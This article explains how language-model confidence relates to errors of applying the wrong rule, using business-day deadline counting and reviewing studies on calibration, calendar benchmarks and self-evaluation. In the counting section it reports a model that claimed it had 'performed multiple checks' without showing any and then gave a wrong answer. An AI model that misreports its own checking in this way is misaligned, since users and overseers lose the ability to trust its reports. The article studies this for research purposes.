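# Whether a Language Model's Confidence Reveals That It Has Applied the Wrong Rule

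## Confidence, calibration and rule errors: the basic ideas

Confidence estimation for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, means giving each answer a number for how likely it is to be right. If wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones, a business can accept the high-scoring answers and have a person check the rest. Scores should also be low when the model follows every step of a procedure correctly but the contract or policy requires a different procedure.

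Deadlines make a good example because anyone with a calendar can check them. Suppose a supplier serves a notice on a customer on Friday 18 December 2026. The contract allows ten business days for a reply, excludes the day of service, and treats 25 December and 1 January as holidays. Day one is Monday 21 December and day four is Thursday 24 December. Christmas Day and the weekend don't count, so day five is Monday 28 December and day eight is Thursday 31 December. New Year's Day and the next weekend don't count either, so day nine is Monday 4 January and the reply is due on day ten, Tuesday 5 January 2027.

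Now change the rule and nothing else:

| Rule carried out | Day 1 | Day 5 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract's rule | Mon 21 Dec | Mon 28 Dec | Tue 5 Jan |
| Calendar days | Sat 19 Dec | Wed 23 Dec | Mon 28 Dec |
| Weekdays, ignoring holidays | Mon 21 Dec | Fri 25 Dec | Fri 1 Jan |
| Business days, counting the day of service | Fri 18 Dec | Thu 24 Dec | Mon 4 Jan |

The counting is correct in every row, with ten numbered days in the right order. The three wrong dates come from a wrong choice about which days count, and that choice may not be shown in the working. All three are too early, so a supplier who trusted one of them might declare the customer in default while the period was still running. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) documents wrong answers to calendar questions from models such as GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, using a benchmark that includes business-day problems.

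### Four ways to misapply a stated rule

A rule-application error is a wrong result that comes from misusing a stated rule. There are four kinds: choosing the wrong rule, giving it the wrong inputs, carrying it out incorrectly, and misreporting the result. Not knowing a fact about the world, such as who signed the contract, is a different problem.

In the last three rows of the table, the model chooses a rule other than the one that governs the case and carries it out correctly. This is a wrong-rule error. The model can also choose the right rule but feed it the wrong input. For example, if the notice is dated Wednesday 16 December but the customer received it on the 18th, a model that starts from the date on the letter and does everything else correctly arrives at Thursday 31 December. It has used the wrong anchor, where the anchor is the event or date from which the period runs. Treating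 the day of service as day one is still a wrong-rule error, because the anchor is correct and the mistake is about whether to count that day.

A slip is a mistake in carrying out the right rule on the right input. For example, skipping 29 December in the count gives Wednesday 6 January, and counting 30 December twice gives Monday 4 January. A model can also reach the right result and then misreport it. It may list the days correctly, ending on 5 January, but then give 4 January in its closing sentence or say that a reply on the 5th would be too late.

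A wrong rule, a slip and a bad closing sentence have each produced the answer Monday 4 January, so the answer alone does not identify the kind of error. The kind hardly matters when ordinary code recomputes the date from the right rule and anchor, because the result will differ from 4 January whatever caused the error. It probably matters a good deal for confidence, because the kinds leave different evidence in the working. A slip leaves a broken sequence, and a contradictory conclusion appears within a line or two of the evidence against it. A wrong rule or a wrong anchor leaves the working intact, so a reader has to go back to the contract to find the error.

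Research on how people learn makes a similar distinction. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) uses a scheme of student errors from programming education. The scheme has one class for arithmetic or transcription slips in otherwise correct work and another for choosing the wrong solution procedure.

### Wrong rules repeat, slips scatter

The distinction between systematic errors and slips is older than language models. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) drew on thousands of students' subtraction tests and found that nearly all systematic errors were small variations on the correct procedure, which they called bugs. One bug is to borrow in every column, even when it isn't necessary. Anyone who knows a student's bug can predict which problems the student will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers. Slips, which are unintentional, can't be predicted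 this way.

A fixed procedure gives the same output every time it runs on the same input. A model that takes "ten business days" to mean ten calendar days will return 28 December each time it makes that choice, and its errors over a thousand notices will follow a predictable pattern. A slip, by contrast, can happen at any of the ten steps and can move the date either way. The most likely results are one day early and one day late, so two slips will sometimes produce the same wrong date.

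In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for bugs of this sort in language models. They used ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the transformation that links each pair, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small edits to a program that solves the puzzle correctly. The researchers ran every edited program and kept only those that reproduced the wrong answer exactly. They found at least one such program for 54% of the errors of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at its high reasoning setting, and for 51% of the errors of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. The most common edit kept the right operation but gave it the wrong attribute, parameter or input value, which in the terms above is closer to a feeding error than to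 a wrong choice of rule.

About half of these errors look as if the model correctly applied a slightly different rule. But the search began from the wrong answer, so a match shows only that an altered rule could have produced that answer. The model may have reached it some other way. The percentages also exclude errors that an initial filter removed. And an ARC solver has to infer the rule from examples, whereas a contract states it.

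Wrong rules are often right part of the time. On the puzzles that every model setting and some people got wrong, 40% of the rules reconstructed for Qwen3.5-27B fitted some but not all of the worked examples, and another 7% fitted all of them. Similarly, the rule that ignores holidays gives the correct deadline for every notice whose ten days contain no holiday, so a company that tested its model on notices from March would see no errors until December.

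How strongly wrong answers coincide is something one can measure. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, puts the same question to a model several times, sets the right answers aside and computes a collision index:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers, and $n_a$ is the number that give a particular wrong answer $a$. The index $C$ is the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random are the same. If six wrong deadlines are all 28 December, $C = 1$. If three are 6 January, two are 4 January and one is 7 January, $C = (6+2+0)/30$, or about 0.27.

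Althoubi compared two sizes of the Qwen3 model with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. Switching it does not change the model's weights. Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter version's index rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Althoubi did not sort the errors by cause, so wrong rules are only one possible explanation, but the increase is what we would expect if reasoning removes slips and leaves settled misreadings in place.

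Confident errors also recur when different people run the test. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) treats a model as confident when its repeated answers agree. It reports that on 28% of the distinct cases from GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every person who ran it. Part of the effect comes from the position of the answer options, and a few of the questions may have faulty answer keys.

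### What a confidence number is

Self-reported confidence is the probability or score that a model gives its own answer, in words or digits. For example, a model prompted for a number from 0 to 100 might write "95". The model generates this number as text, just as it generates the answer.

Token probability is a different quantity. A model writes in tokens, pieces of text about a word long or shorter, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probabilities of the tokens in an answer measure how strongly the model favored that wording, given everything before it. In the deadline case, the probability of the final date is close to useless for detecting a wrong rule. By the time the model writes that date, its own list has already ended with "28 December: day 10", and nearly every plausible continuation copies the date from there. The probability should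 therefore be near 1 whether or not business days were the right thing to count. Any uncertainty about what to count would have appeared much earlier, when the model settled that choice.

Althoubi provides some evidence for this reading. In a formula fitted to predict correctness from six signals, the answer's token probability had a positive weight when Qwen3-8B ran without reasoning and a negative weight when it reasoned first. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the weight was negative in both modes. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general limit. A model that always writes its most probable token necessarily gives the highest probability to the answer it chose. That probability can vary between questions, but it can never favor a rival answer to the same question.

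Self-reported confidence may draw on more than token probability. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions and found that six measures of token probability together explained only 10% of the variation in the model's stated confidence. The model's internal activity just after the answer explained 38%. They conclude that the stated number reflects an evaluation, made after the answer is complete, of how well the answer fits the question. Such an evaluation could in principle detect a wrong rule, but only if the model used the right rule when evaluating. A model that read "business days" as "days" when it counted may well read it the same way when it rates the result.

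Token probabilities are often unavailable. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, list the interfaces of OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among those that do not return them. The remaining options are to use the model's self-reported confidence, or to ask several times and use the share of answers that agree. The same paper found that self-reported confidence is coarse. When Qwen3-32B classified the sentiment of short texts, it used only eight different confidence values and gave exactly 95% more than half the time.

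Confidence values also cluster near the top of the scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B gave fewer than 5% of their answers to mathematics questions a confidence below one half, and that the values for wrong answers clustered near the top along with those for right ones.

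A model's stated confidence also depends on how it is asked for. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for confidence in several formats. Scores from 0 to 100 and a choice among five verbal labels had a rank correlation of 0.13, where 1 would mean the same ordering. Of 15,000 numeric scores, 13,121 were 90 or higher. When a third format let the models pass and penalized wrong answers, they passed on 27% of the questions with those high scores.

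### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence number can be good in two separate ways. For $N$ answers, let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, from 0 to 1, and let $z_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70%, and so on for every level. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $b$ by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

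$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Zero is best. The Brier score works answer by answer and takes the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, so that lower is again better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which has a much friendlier meaning than its name. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

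$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence would ruin a model's calibration without changing its AUROC.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help identify its errors. If a model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence in each answer and gets 80 right, all the answers fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.8, so the ECE is zero. But the right and wrong answers all have the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5, and the confidence scores can't help identify which 20 answers are wrong. Wang and colleagues note more generally that constant confidence equal to accuracy always has zero ECE.

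A second model, also right on 80 of 100 cases, reports 90% confidence on each right answer and 60% on each wrong one. Its confidence is 10 percentage points too low on the right answers and 60 points too high on the wrong ones, so its ECE is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20, much worse than the constant model's. Yet its AUROC is 1, and a cut-off at 75% would accept every right answer and reject every wrong one. With the constant model, a cut-off accepts either everything or nothing, so it cannot trade coverage (the share of cases answered) for a lower selective risk (the error rate among accepted answers).

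The Brier score prefers the second model, 0.08 to 0.16, because it rewards both properties at once. A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 for weather forecasts separates them:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the calibration error calculated with squared gaps. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level differs from overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. The constant model scores 0 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.16, and the second model scores 0.08 − 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.08.

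Real models can come close to the constant one. Ghosh and colleagues applied the decomposition to 842 trivia and mathematics questions. Their Qwen2.5 models' self-reported confidence looked better calibrated than agreement among repeated answers, with an ECE of 0.037 against 0.070, but its resolution was half as large, 0.032 against 0.064. The models answered only 28% of the questions correctly, and the self-reports, once calibrated, mostly stayed near that figure regardless of the question.

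Gemma 4 31B's reported confidence was even closer to constant, but it was not calibrated. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that the model gave a confidence of 100 on over 98% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. None of the four models compared got even half of the test right. Across two multiple-choice benchmarks, the four models' numeric self-reports had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68, whether or not Gemma's MMLU-Pro result is included. Token probabilities did better, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80.

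Results depend heavily on the task. Kumaran and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.74 for the self-reports of Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), two newer models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, judged whether texts contained unsupported claims. Their wrong verdicts, like their right ones, were most common in the highest confidence band.

A model can have a fairly good AUROC even if its confidence doesn't separate wrong-rule errors from right answers, because AUROC pools errors of every kind. Take a third invented model, again right on 80 of 100 deadlines, with 90% confidence on each right answer. Ten of its errors are slips, on which it reports 50%. In the other ten, it applies the wrong rule by counting calendar days, but counts them without a slip and reports 90%. Every right answer outranks every slip and ties with every calendar-day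 count, so the AUROC is 0.75, about what Gemma 3 27B reached on trivia. The ECE is only 0.06. For the wrong-rule errors alone, the AUROC is 0.5. An experimenter who wants to know whether confidence falls when a model applies the wrong rule has to score those errors separately.

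## How often models miscount days and misapply other explicit rules

Small open language models get most calendar questions wrong on CivilTime-Bench, the test set used in *When 1+1 ≠ 2*. The best model tested, GPT-5-nano, misses about a quarter. The benchmark's 11 task types include counting business days, carrying a time across the international date line, adding minutes to a clock time on the night the clocks change, and resolving phrases such as "the Monday after next". A program generated 60,011 training questions and 10,000 test questions. GPT-5 Pro wrote another 500 test questions in the style of everyday work requests, and three people checked them.

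An answer must take one of five forms: a date or week label, a timestamp with its offset from UTC (the world's reference time), a pair of timestamps for a clock time that occurs twice, an interval, or the word ABSTAIN when no valid time exists. The scoring program removes small differences in notation, such as missing seconds, and then checks for an exact match, so an answer that is off by one minute scores zero.

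The researchers also report how many answers have a valid form, whether or not they are correct. Subtracting the exact matches leaves the well-formed wrong answers. These are the dangerous errors, because a program that expects a date will accept them. The table gives percentages of the 500 realistic questions, first with a minimal prompt and then with a prompt that restates the conventions and the answer forms.

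| Model | Right | Well-formed but wrong | Right, conventions restated | Well-formed but wrong, conventions restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 73.2 | 22.4 | 73.0 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.8 | 39.0 | 63.0 | 36.4 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 28.0 | 26.0 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 17.0 | 39.2 | 20.8 | 53.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.0 | 44.8 | 30.2 | 69.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2 | 19.2 | 13.2 | 51.0 |

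The seventh model, Llama-3.1-8B, was not trained to follow instructions. It mostly repeated the minimal prompt and scored zero, so its score doesn't measure its ability to do calendar calculations.

The four open models scored only 10 to 28% partly because they had trouble with the answer format. About half of Phi-4's well-formed answers were right. Restating the conventions in the prompt fixed much of the format problem, but in all four models more of the newly well-formed answers were wrong than right. Qwen's share of well-formed answers rose from 29% to 64%, while its share of right answers rose by only three points. On the generated questions, the longer prompt sometimes lowered accuracy. Phi-4's share of well-formed answers rose from 74.6% to 97.8%, but its share of right answers fell from 40.8% to 35.8%. A business that improves its prompt this way will see fewer malformed answers but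 may get more wrong dates in the correct format.

### Business days on the benchmark

The business-day questions ask for the date 5 to 15 business days after a given start. The reference answer counts the next weekday as day one, skips weekends but not public holidays, and sets the time to 09:00. The same rule wrongly gave Friday 1 January for the notice served on 18 December, so a model could do well on this part of the benchmark and still miscalculate every deadline whose period includes a weekday holiday.

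The small models, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen, each answered at most 3.0% of the generated business-day questions correctly, even with the conventions restated. Only the date-line questions were as hard for all three, at 1.9% or less. Gemma scored 55.0% on questions about the hour skipped when clocks go forward, so it did not struggle with calendars in general.

That 3% probably understates how well the models count days. A model that finds the right day but gives the wrong UTC offset, or leaves out the 09:00, scores zero. The researchers also capped answers at 128 tokens where the interface allowed it, which leaves little room to list ten or fifteen dates. The models that failed almost completely were also small, so their scores are a poor guide to how a large model would do if it wrote the days out one by one.

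The score also can't separate the four kinds of error, because it depends only on the final answer. The researchers list typical failures but don't count how often each one occurs. One example is picking the first of two repeated clock times when the question calls for the second, which looks like a wrong-rule error.

Solved examples give some indirect evidence about why models make these errors. Qwen's accuracy on the realistic questions rose from 10.2% to 51.8% when the prompt included eight solved examples of the same type. Part of that gain came from better formatting, but accuracy among well-formed answers also rose, from about 35% to 55%. Since eight examples can show a model which convention to use but can't teach it much arithmetic, at least some of the earlier errors probably came from choosing the wrong convention.

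Among the questions GPT-5-nano answered, its accuracy was about 80% with two examples and 82% with eight. Its overall score fell from 76.6% to 67.8% because the scoring counts a missing answer as wrong, and the model answered 478 of the 500 questions with two examples but only 412 with eight.

Further training on the generated questions looks like a cure until the wording changes:

| Model after training | Generated questions | Realistic questions | Drop in points |
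|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.6% | 39.6% | 47.0 |
| Phi-4 | 74.6% | 36.6% | 38.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.4% | 45.2% | 36.2 |

Some of the drop is an artifact, because Mistral returned no answer to 68 of the realistic questions, and 25 of those questions require a date instead of the week number required in training. But Phi-4 and Llama answered every question, and Phi-4 did better on the realistic questions (45.0%) when it had the conventions in its prompt and no extra training. The trained Phi-4 seems to have learned procedures that it could apply only to questions with familiar phrasing. If so, a company that tests a trained model on its own templates will badly overestimate how well the model handles a customer's letter.

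### Counting with nothing to know

CivilTime-Bench tests knowledge and execution together, since a model has to know Kathmandu's UTC offset as well as add the minutes. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) removed the need for such knowledge by asking models to count the letters in a row of identical ones, such as "a, a, a". The rule is to add one for each letter, and there is no plausible rival rule.

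Each test starts with one letter and adds one more at a time, with one question per length, until the model is clearly failing. The result is a string of right and wrong answers. Suppose it has $n$ entries. For a cut after length $k$, let $c_1$ be the number of right answers up to the cut and $c_2$ the number after it, so that the two success rates are $p_1 = c_1/k$ and $p_2 = c_2/(n-k)$. The log-likelihood of the whole record is then

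$$\ell(k) = c_1 \ln p_1 + (k-c_1)\ln(1-p_1) + c_2 \ln p_2 + (n-k-c_2)\ln(1-p_2)$$

The counting capacity is the cut $k$ that maximizes $\ell(k)$, with $p_1$ above one half and $p_2$ below it. If a model is right at every length up to 50 except 23, and wrong at every length from 51 to 70, its capacity is 50 and the miss at 23 is a slip. Slips like this occurred in nearly every measurement, with the model recovering after its first wrong answer in 284 of 296.

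Dai and Fan revised their method after the May 2026 version of *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*. In that version, they measured what they called Stable Counting Capacity by testing 16 random lengths around a target and moving to longer sequences as long as the average error stayed below 5% of the target. They also concluded, much more boldly than in the later version, that models only imitate rule following until some internal resource runs out. The later version requires exact answers and treats the link between counting and long practical tasks as a hypothesis.

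Across 205 models the median capacity was 50 letters. The highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. These are some of the others, all without tools:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

Repeated tests of one model can vary by 20 or 30%, so differences of that size mean little. The larger differences show that newer models are not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 reached only 158 without reasoning, about a quarter of its predecessor's figure, and Claude Fable 5, which is newer still, reached 317. Across 77 models that allow reasoning to be switched on and off, reasoning made no difference in the median, although it used 224 times as many tokens. This limit therefore applies to large models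 and reasoning models as well as small ones.

These models may still be able to count business days, though. Nearly every model in the catalogue counted past ten, with the clear exception of Llama 3.2 1B, which stopped at two. More importantly, dates have names, so a model that writes "28 December: day 5" can find its place again, which it can't do after writing "a: 43" when every item is an "a". Dai and Fan tested this explanation with tasks in which every step has a label. Claude Sonnet 5 had a counting capacity of 89, but it kept a running total through 320 updates without breaking down. GPT-5.6 Terra had a capacity of 115 and followed a small state machine, a table of rules for moving from one state to the next, through up to 320 steps with 97% of its answers right.

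Counting days in a contract seems much more like keeping a running total than like counting letters. A strong model that can write out its steps should easily manage ten or even ninety labeled ones. When such a model gets a deadline wrong, it more likely started from the wrong date or counted the wrong days than lost count.

Because the rule is fixed, the counting test comes close to excluding wrong-rule errors by design. It can also partly separate the remaining kinds, because Dai and Fan classified the visible reasoning behind 697 wrong answers:

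- In 95 cases the model counted in groups and got the size of the last group wrong, which is a slip.
- In 56 it used a valid formula, such as commas plus one, on a number of commas it had never counted. That is the right rule with the wrong input.
- In 247 it counted its own copy of the sequence, or a numbered list of its own making, and lost touch with the original.
- In 55 the answer never made it from the reasoning into the reply, which is a reporting failure.

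In most of the other cases, the model either repeated its checks until its token budget ran out or gave a number without counting. Visible reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model computes, and some providers show only a summary of it, so these counts describe the text and not necessarily the cause of the errors. Still, in 434 of the 697 cases, the final number did not follow from the reasoning above it. One model, given 37 letters to count, showed no work but wrote that it had "performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count" and then answered 36.

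A one-line program would count the letters perfectly if it received the right sequence, but a model can miscopy a long sequence into the tool call. In a test of two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash copied exactly up to 420 letters and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448. Beyond those lengths, Gemini dropped whole blocks of letters and Claude added extra ones. Passing the program a reference to the stored text avoids these errors because the model doesn't have to retype it.

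### Rules inside long business procedures

A contract rarely states its deadline rule without other provisions around it. *SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle rules inside long procedures. The researchers drew on logs of real work that departments at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, had given to language models. They built 397 tasks from the 23 most common scenarios, with instructions averaging 5,040 tokens. A typical task gives the model a branching procedure and a customer conversation, and asks for the correct next step or a structured judgment.

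A fully correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer in the right format scores 0.2, and anything else scores 0. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning, got 132 tasks fully right, or 33%. Claude Opus 4 with reasoning got 131. The researchers picked cases that reflected the trouble users were having, so the failure rate of two thirds is much higher than one would expect in ordinary use. But these were leading models of 2025 with reasoning switched on, so small model size doesn't explain the failures. Reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 35 to 46 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4's from 38 to 44.

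This design comes closest of the three to separating a wrong choice of rule from a wrong calculation. The researchers sorted the well-formed wrong answers of the three best models into departures from the procedure, misreadings of the conversation, and calculation errors, and an answer could have more than one fault. Of Claude Opus 4's 227 such answers, 151 departed from the procedure, 149 misread the conversation, and 60 had calculation errors. In all three models, departures from the procedure were at least two and a half times as common as calculation errors.

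In one of those departures, models tended to follow a general rule even when an exception applied. For example, they followed Step 3 although the procedure said that Step 9 takes priority when a query involves both. In the deadline problem, a model that counts every weekday although another clause excludes holidays makes the same mistake. In other cases, reasoning models skipped steps because they wrongly treated a precondition as satisfied. Those models may have understood the written rule, but they applied it to incorrect facts.

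The time calculations are the most instructive part. In one scenario the model rates a customer service agent, and part of the job is to work out how long the agent left the customer waiting. The conversation gives a timestamp for every message, so the arithmetic is a subtraction. With the full task in front of them, Claude Opus 4 was right 40% of the time and Doubao-Seed-1.6, from ByteDance, 30%. (These figures presumably cover the waiting time alone. On the scenario as a whole, the best models averaged 20 out of 100, which is what a well-formed wrong answer earns.)

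Wang, Tang and colleagues then removed the surrounding material in stages. First they kept the whole procedure but asked only about the waiting time, and both models' accuracy rose by more than 20 points. Next they cut the procedure down to the part about waiting times, and accuracy rose again. Finally they dropped the procedure and asked the question directly, and Claude, Doubao and DeepSeek all reached 90%.

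So the models could do the calculation, and most of the errors came from the surrounding material. Good results on short, clean date questions therefore don't show that a model will get deadlines right in a forty-page contract. Extracting the relevant clause and dates first, then asking the deadline question separately, might reduce the errors. But the extraction can also go wrong, and the experiment doesn't measure that because the researchers did the simplifying themselves.

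The last 10% of failures were input errors. The models found the right part of the conversation and the relevant timestamps, but chose the wrong ones for the calculation. When the researchers asked whether the chosen segment met the waiting-time condition, all three models answered correctly. This is encouraging, but the question pointed directly to the error, so a reviewer would have to know where the error was to ask it. In another scenario, the models often slipped by miscalculating the median number of stores after picking the right range of dates.

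Models can also apply the right rule to a statutory deadline and still reach the wrong date. *Time as Structure* (2026) tested models on tribunal cases. The strongest model correctly subtracted the one day that the rule requires in all seven of its answers, but it got only three of six deadlines exactly right. Three smaller models applied that convention in only one of their 21 answers. The sample is very small, but it suggests that the strongest model's remaining errors came from other parts of the calculation, which a check on that convention would miss.

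## What a model reports when it has applied the wrong rule

A language model seems to rate its answer before anyone asks for a rating. Kumaran and colleagues tested this in Gemma 3 27B, in the same study where they found that token probabilities explain only a tenth of the variation in the model's stated confidence. They considered whether the model computes its confidence when prompted for a number, by looking back over the question and answer, or evaluates the answer as soon as it is complete and stores the result to report later.

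The researchers changed the model's internal activity at chosen points in the text and measured the effect on its stated confidence. At the line break directly after the answer, adding a pattern typical of high confidence raised the stated confidence, and adding a low-confidence pattern lowered it. The same change one token later had no effect. Copying the activity at the line break from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one also lowered the stated confidence, although the question and the answer stayed the same.

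The researchers then used a short prompt that asked the model for its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, and cut links between points in the text. Cutting the link from the place where the model writes the digit back to the question and answer changed the digit in about 10% of cases, no more than a control cut did. Cutting the link to the line break changed it in about 21%. So the digit mostly comes from an evaluation the model has already stored. The same pattern appeared on mathematics questions, in Qwen 2.5 7B, and largely in a reasoning model, Magistral Small.

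This is mildly good news for deadlines. The line break after "28 December" comes after the contract, the question and the whole count, so the evaluation can use all of them, including the word "business". Changes made just before the answer, at the point that produces its first word, had no effect on stated confidence, so choosing an answer and rating it are partly separate computations.

### The best case for self-report

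In April 2026, Kumaran and colleagues published a follow-up that tested whether the stored evaluation helps a model catch its own mistakes. Without showing any reasoning, Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence in each answer on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a separate prompt, the model saw its own answer and replied Y or N to indicate whether it was correct. It then answered the trivia question again.

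The first answers were right 75.5% of the time and the second answers 79.2%. The gain is small because the model approved most of its errors. It replied Y to 68% of its wrong answers and 98% of its right ones. It replaced 97% of the wrong answers it rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it approved, but only about a third of the replacements were right. (The range across groups of answers is 28 to 40% in a figure caption and 29 to 34% in the text.) Of every 100 wrong answers, the model rejected 32, replaced 49 and corrected about 16.

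Gemma's stated confidence was a good predictor of whether it would later approve its own answer (Y) or reject it (N). AUROC here measures how well a score separates approved answers from rejected ones, not right answers from wrong ones. Token probability alone had an AUROC of 0.668, and adding stated confidence raised it to 0.832. Among wrong answers alone, token probability was near chance at 0.481, while stated confidence reached 0.737. Gemma had usually stated lower confidence in the errors it later rejected than in those it approved.

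The model's activity at the line break contained more information than its stated confidence. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's internal activity. One trained to predict the Y or N had an AUROC of 0.986 overall and between 0.89 and 0.96 on wrong answers alone, depending on the analysis. The probe also had some success predicting which replacements would be right (0.614), while stated confidence was close to chance (0.524).

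The activity also seems to contribute to error detection. When the researchers scrambled the answer inside the model, it almost lost its ability to detect errors, and restoring the original activity at the line break alone recovered about 74% of that ability. The main results held in Qwen 2.5 7B, and the probe results also held when Gemma judged whether one sentence follows from another.

This is good evidence that a self-report contains information about errors, but predicting the model's verdict is different from predicting whether its first answer was right. Stated confidence predicted the first answer's correctness with an AUROC of 0.74, slightly below the 0.76 for token probability.

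Kumaran investigated that difference in June 2026 with eight models, four of them reasoning models. Each model answered a question, gave its confidence, and then had to either submit the answer to a user or withhold it. Confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC, and the gap was about as large in the reasoning models as in the others. For the four models without reasoning, Kumaran then removed the part of their verbal confidence ratings explained by token probability. The remainder still predicted the choice to submit (median AUROC 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (0.49).

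On this account, stated confidence measures how likely a model is to keep its answer, so it would be a poor guide to whether the model has applied the wrong rule. If a model wrongly counts calendar days and gets 28 December, nothing in its calculation would lead it to change that answer.

The trivia task also differs greatly from reading a contract. Kumaran and colleagues chose it because the answers involve no written reasoning to revisit, and they compare the model's self-evaluation to human recognition memory. Someone who can't recall a name may still recognize that the name they came up with is wrong. 28 December is unlikely to look wrong in that way, because nothing about the date is odd. Finding the error requires rereading the clause and counting again. A model that wrote out its count might notice a Saturday in the list, though, which is one reason to expect models to catch more of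 these errors when they show their working.

Gemma was also better at rejecting wrong answers that it hadn't produced. GPT-4o wrote false answers to 1,929 of the questions, and the prompt presented them as a candidate's. Gemma's d′, a measure of sensitivity that is 0 when a model can't tell right answers from wrong ones, was 1.67 for its own answers, 2.57 for plausible false ones and 5.08 for answers from an unrelated subject. This probably exaggerates the difference, because the false answers covered both questions that Gemma could answer and questions that it couldn't. Still, an experiment that plants errors in a model's context doesn't reproduce the fact that the model favored its own errors enough to write them.

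### Larger models and harder tasks

Confidence is more informative in some newer models on problems that need reasoning. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to solve each problem. After each attempt, Kale showed them their solution and asked how likely it was to be right.

| Model | Task | AUROC before solving | AUROC after solving | ECE before | ECE after |
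|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic puzzles | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

Claude's result on mathematics is the most encouraging, since confidence went from chance level to 0.79 once there was a solution to look at. The logic puzzles are closer to applying stated rules, but there Claude's ranking got no better with a solution, and its calibration got clearly worse. Perhaps a fluent solution reads well whether or not it satisfies the puzzle's constraints. Kale also found that confidence stayed high after hallucinated answers.

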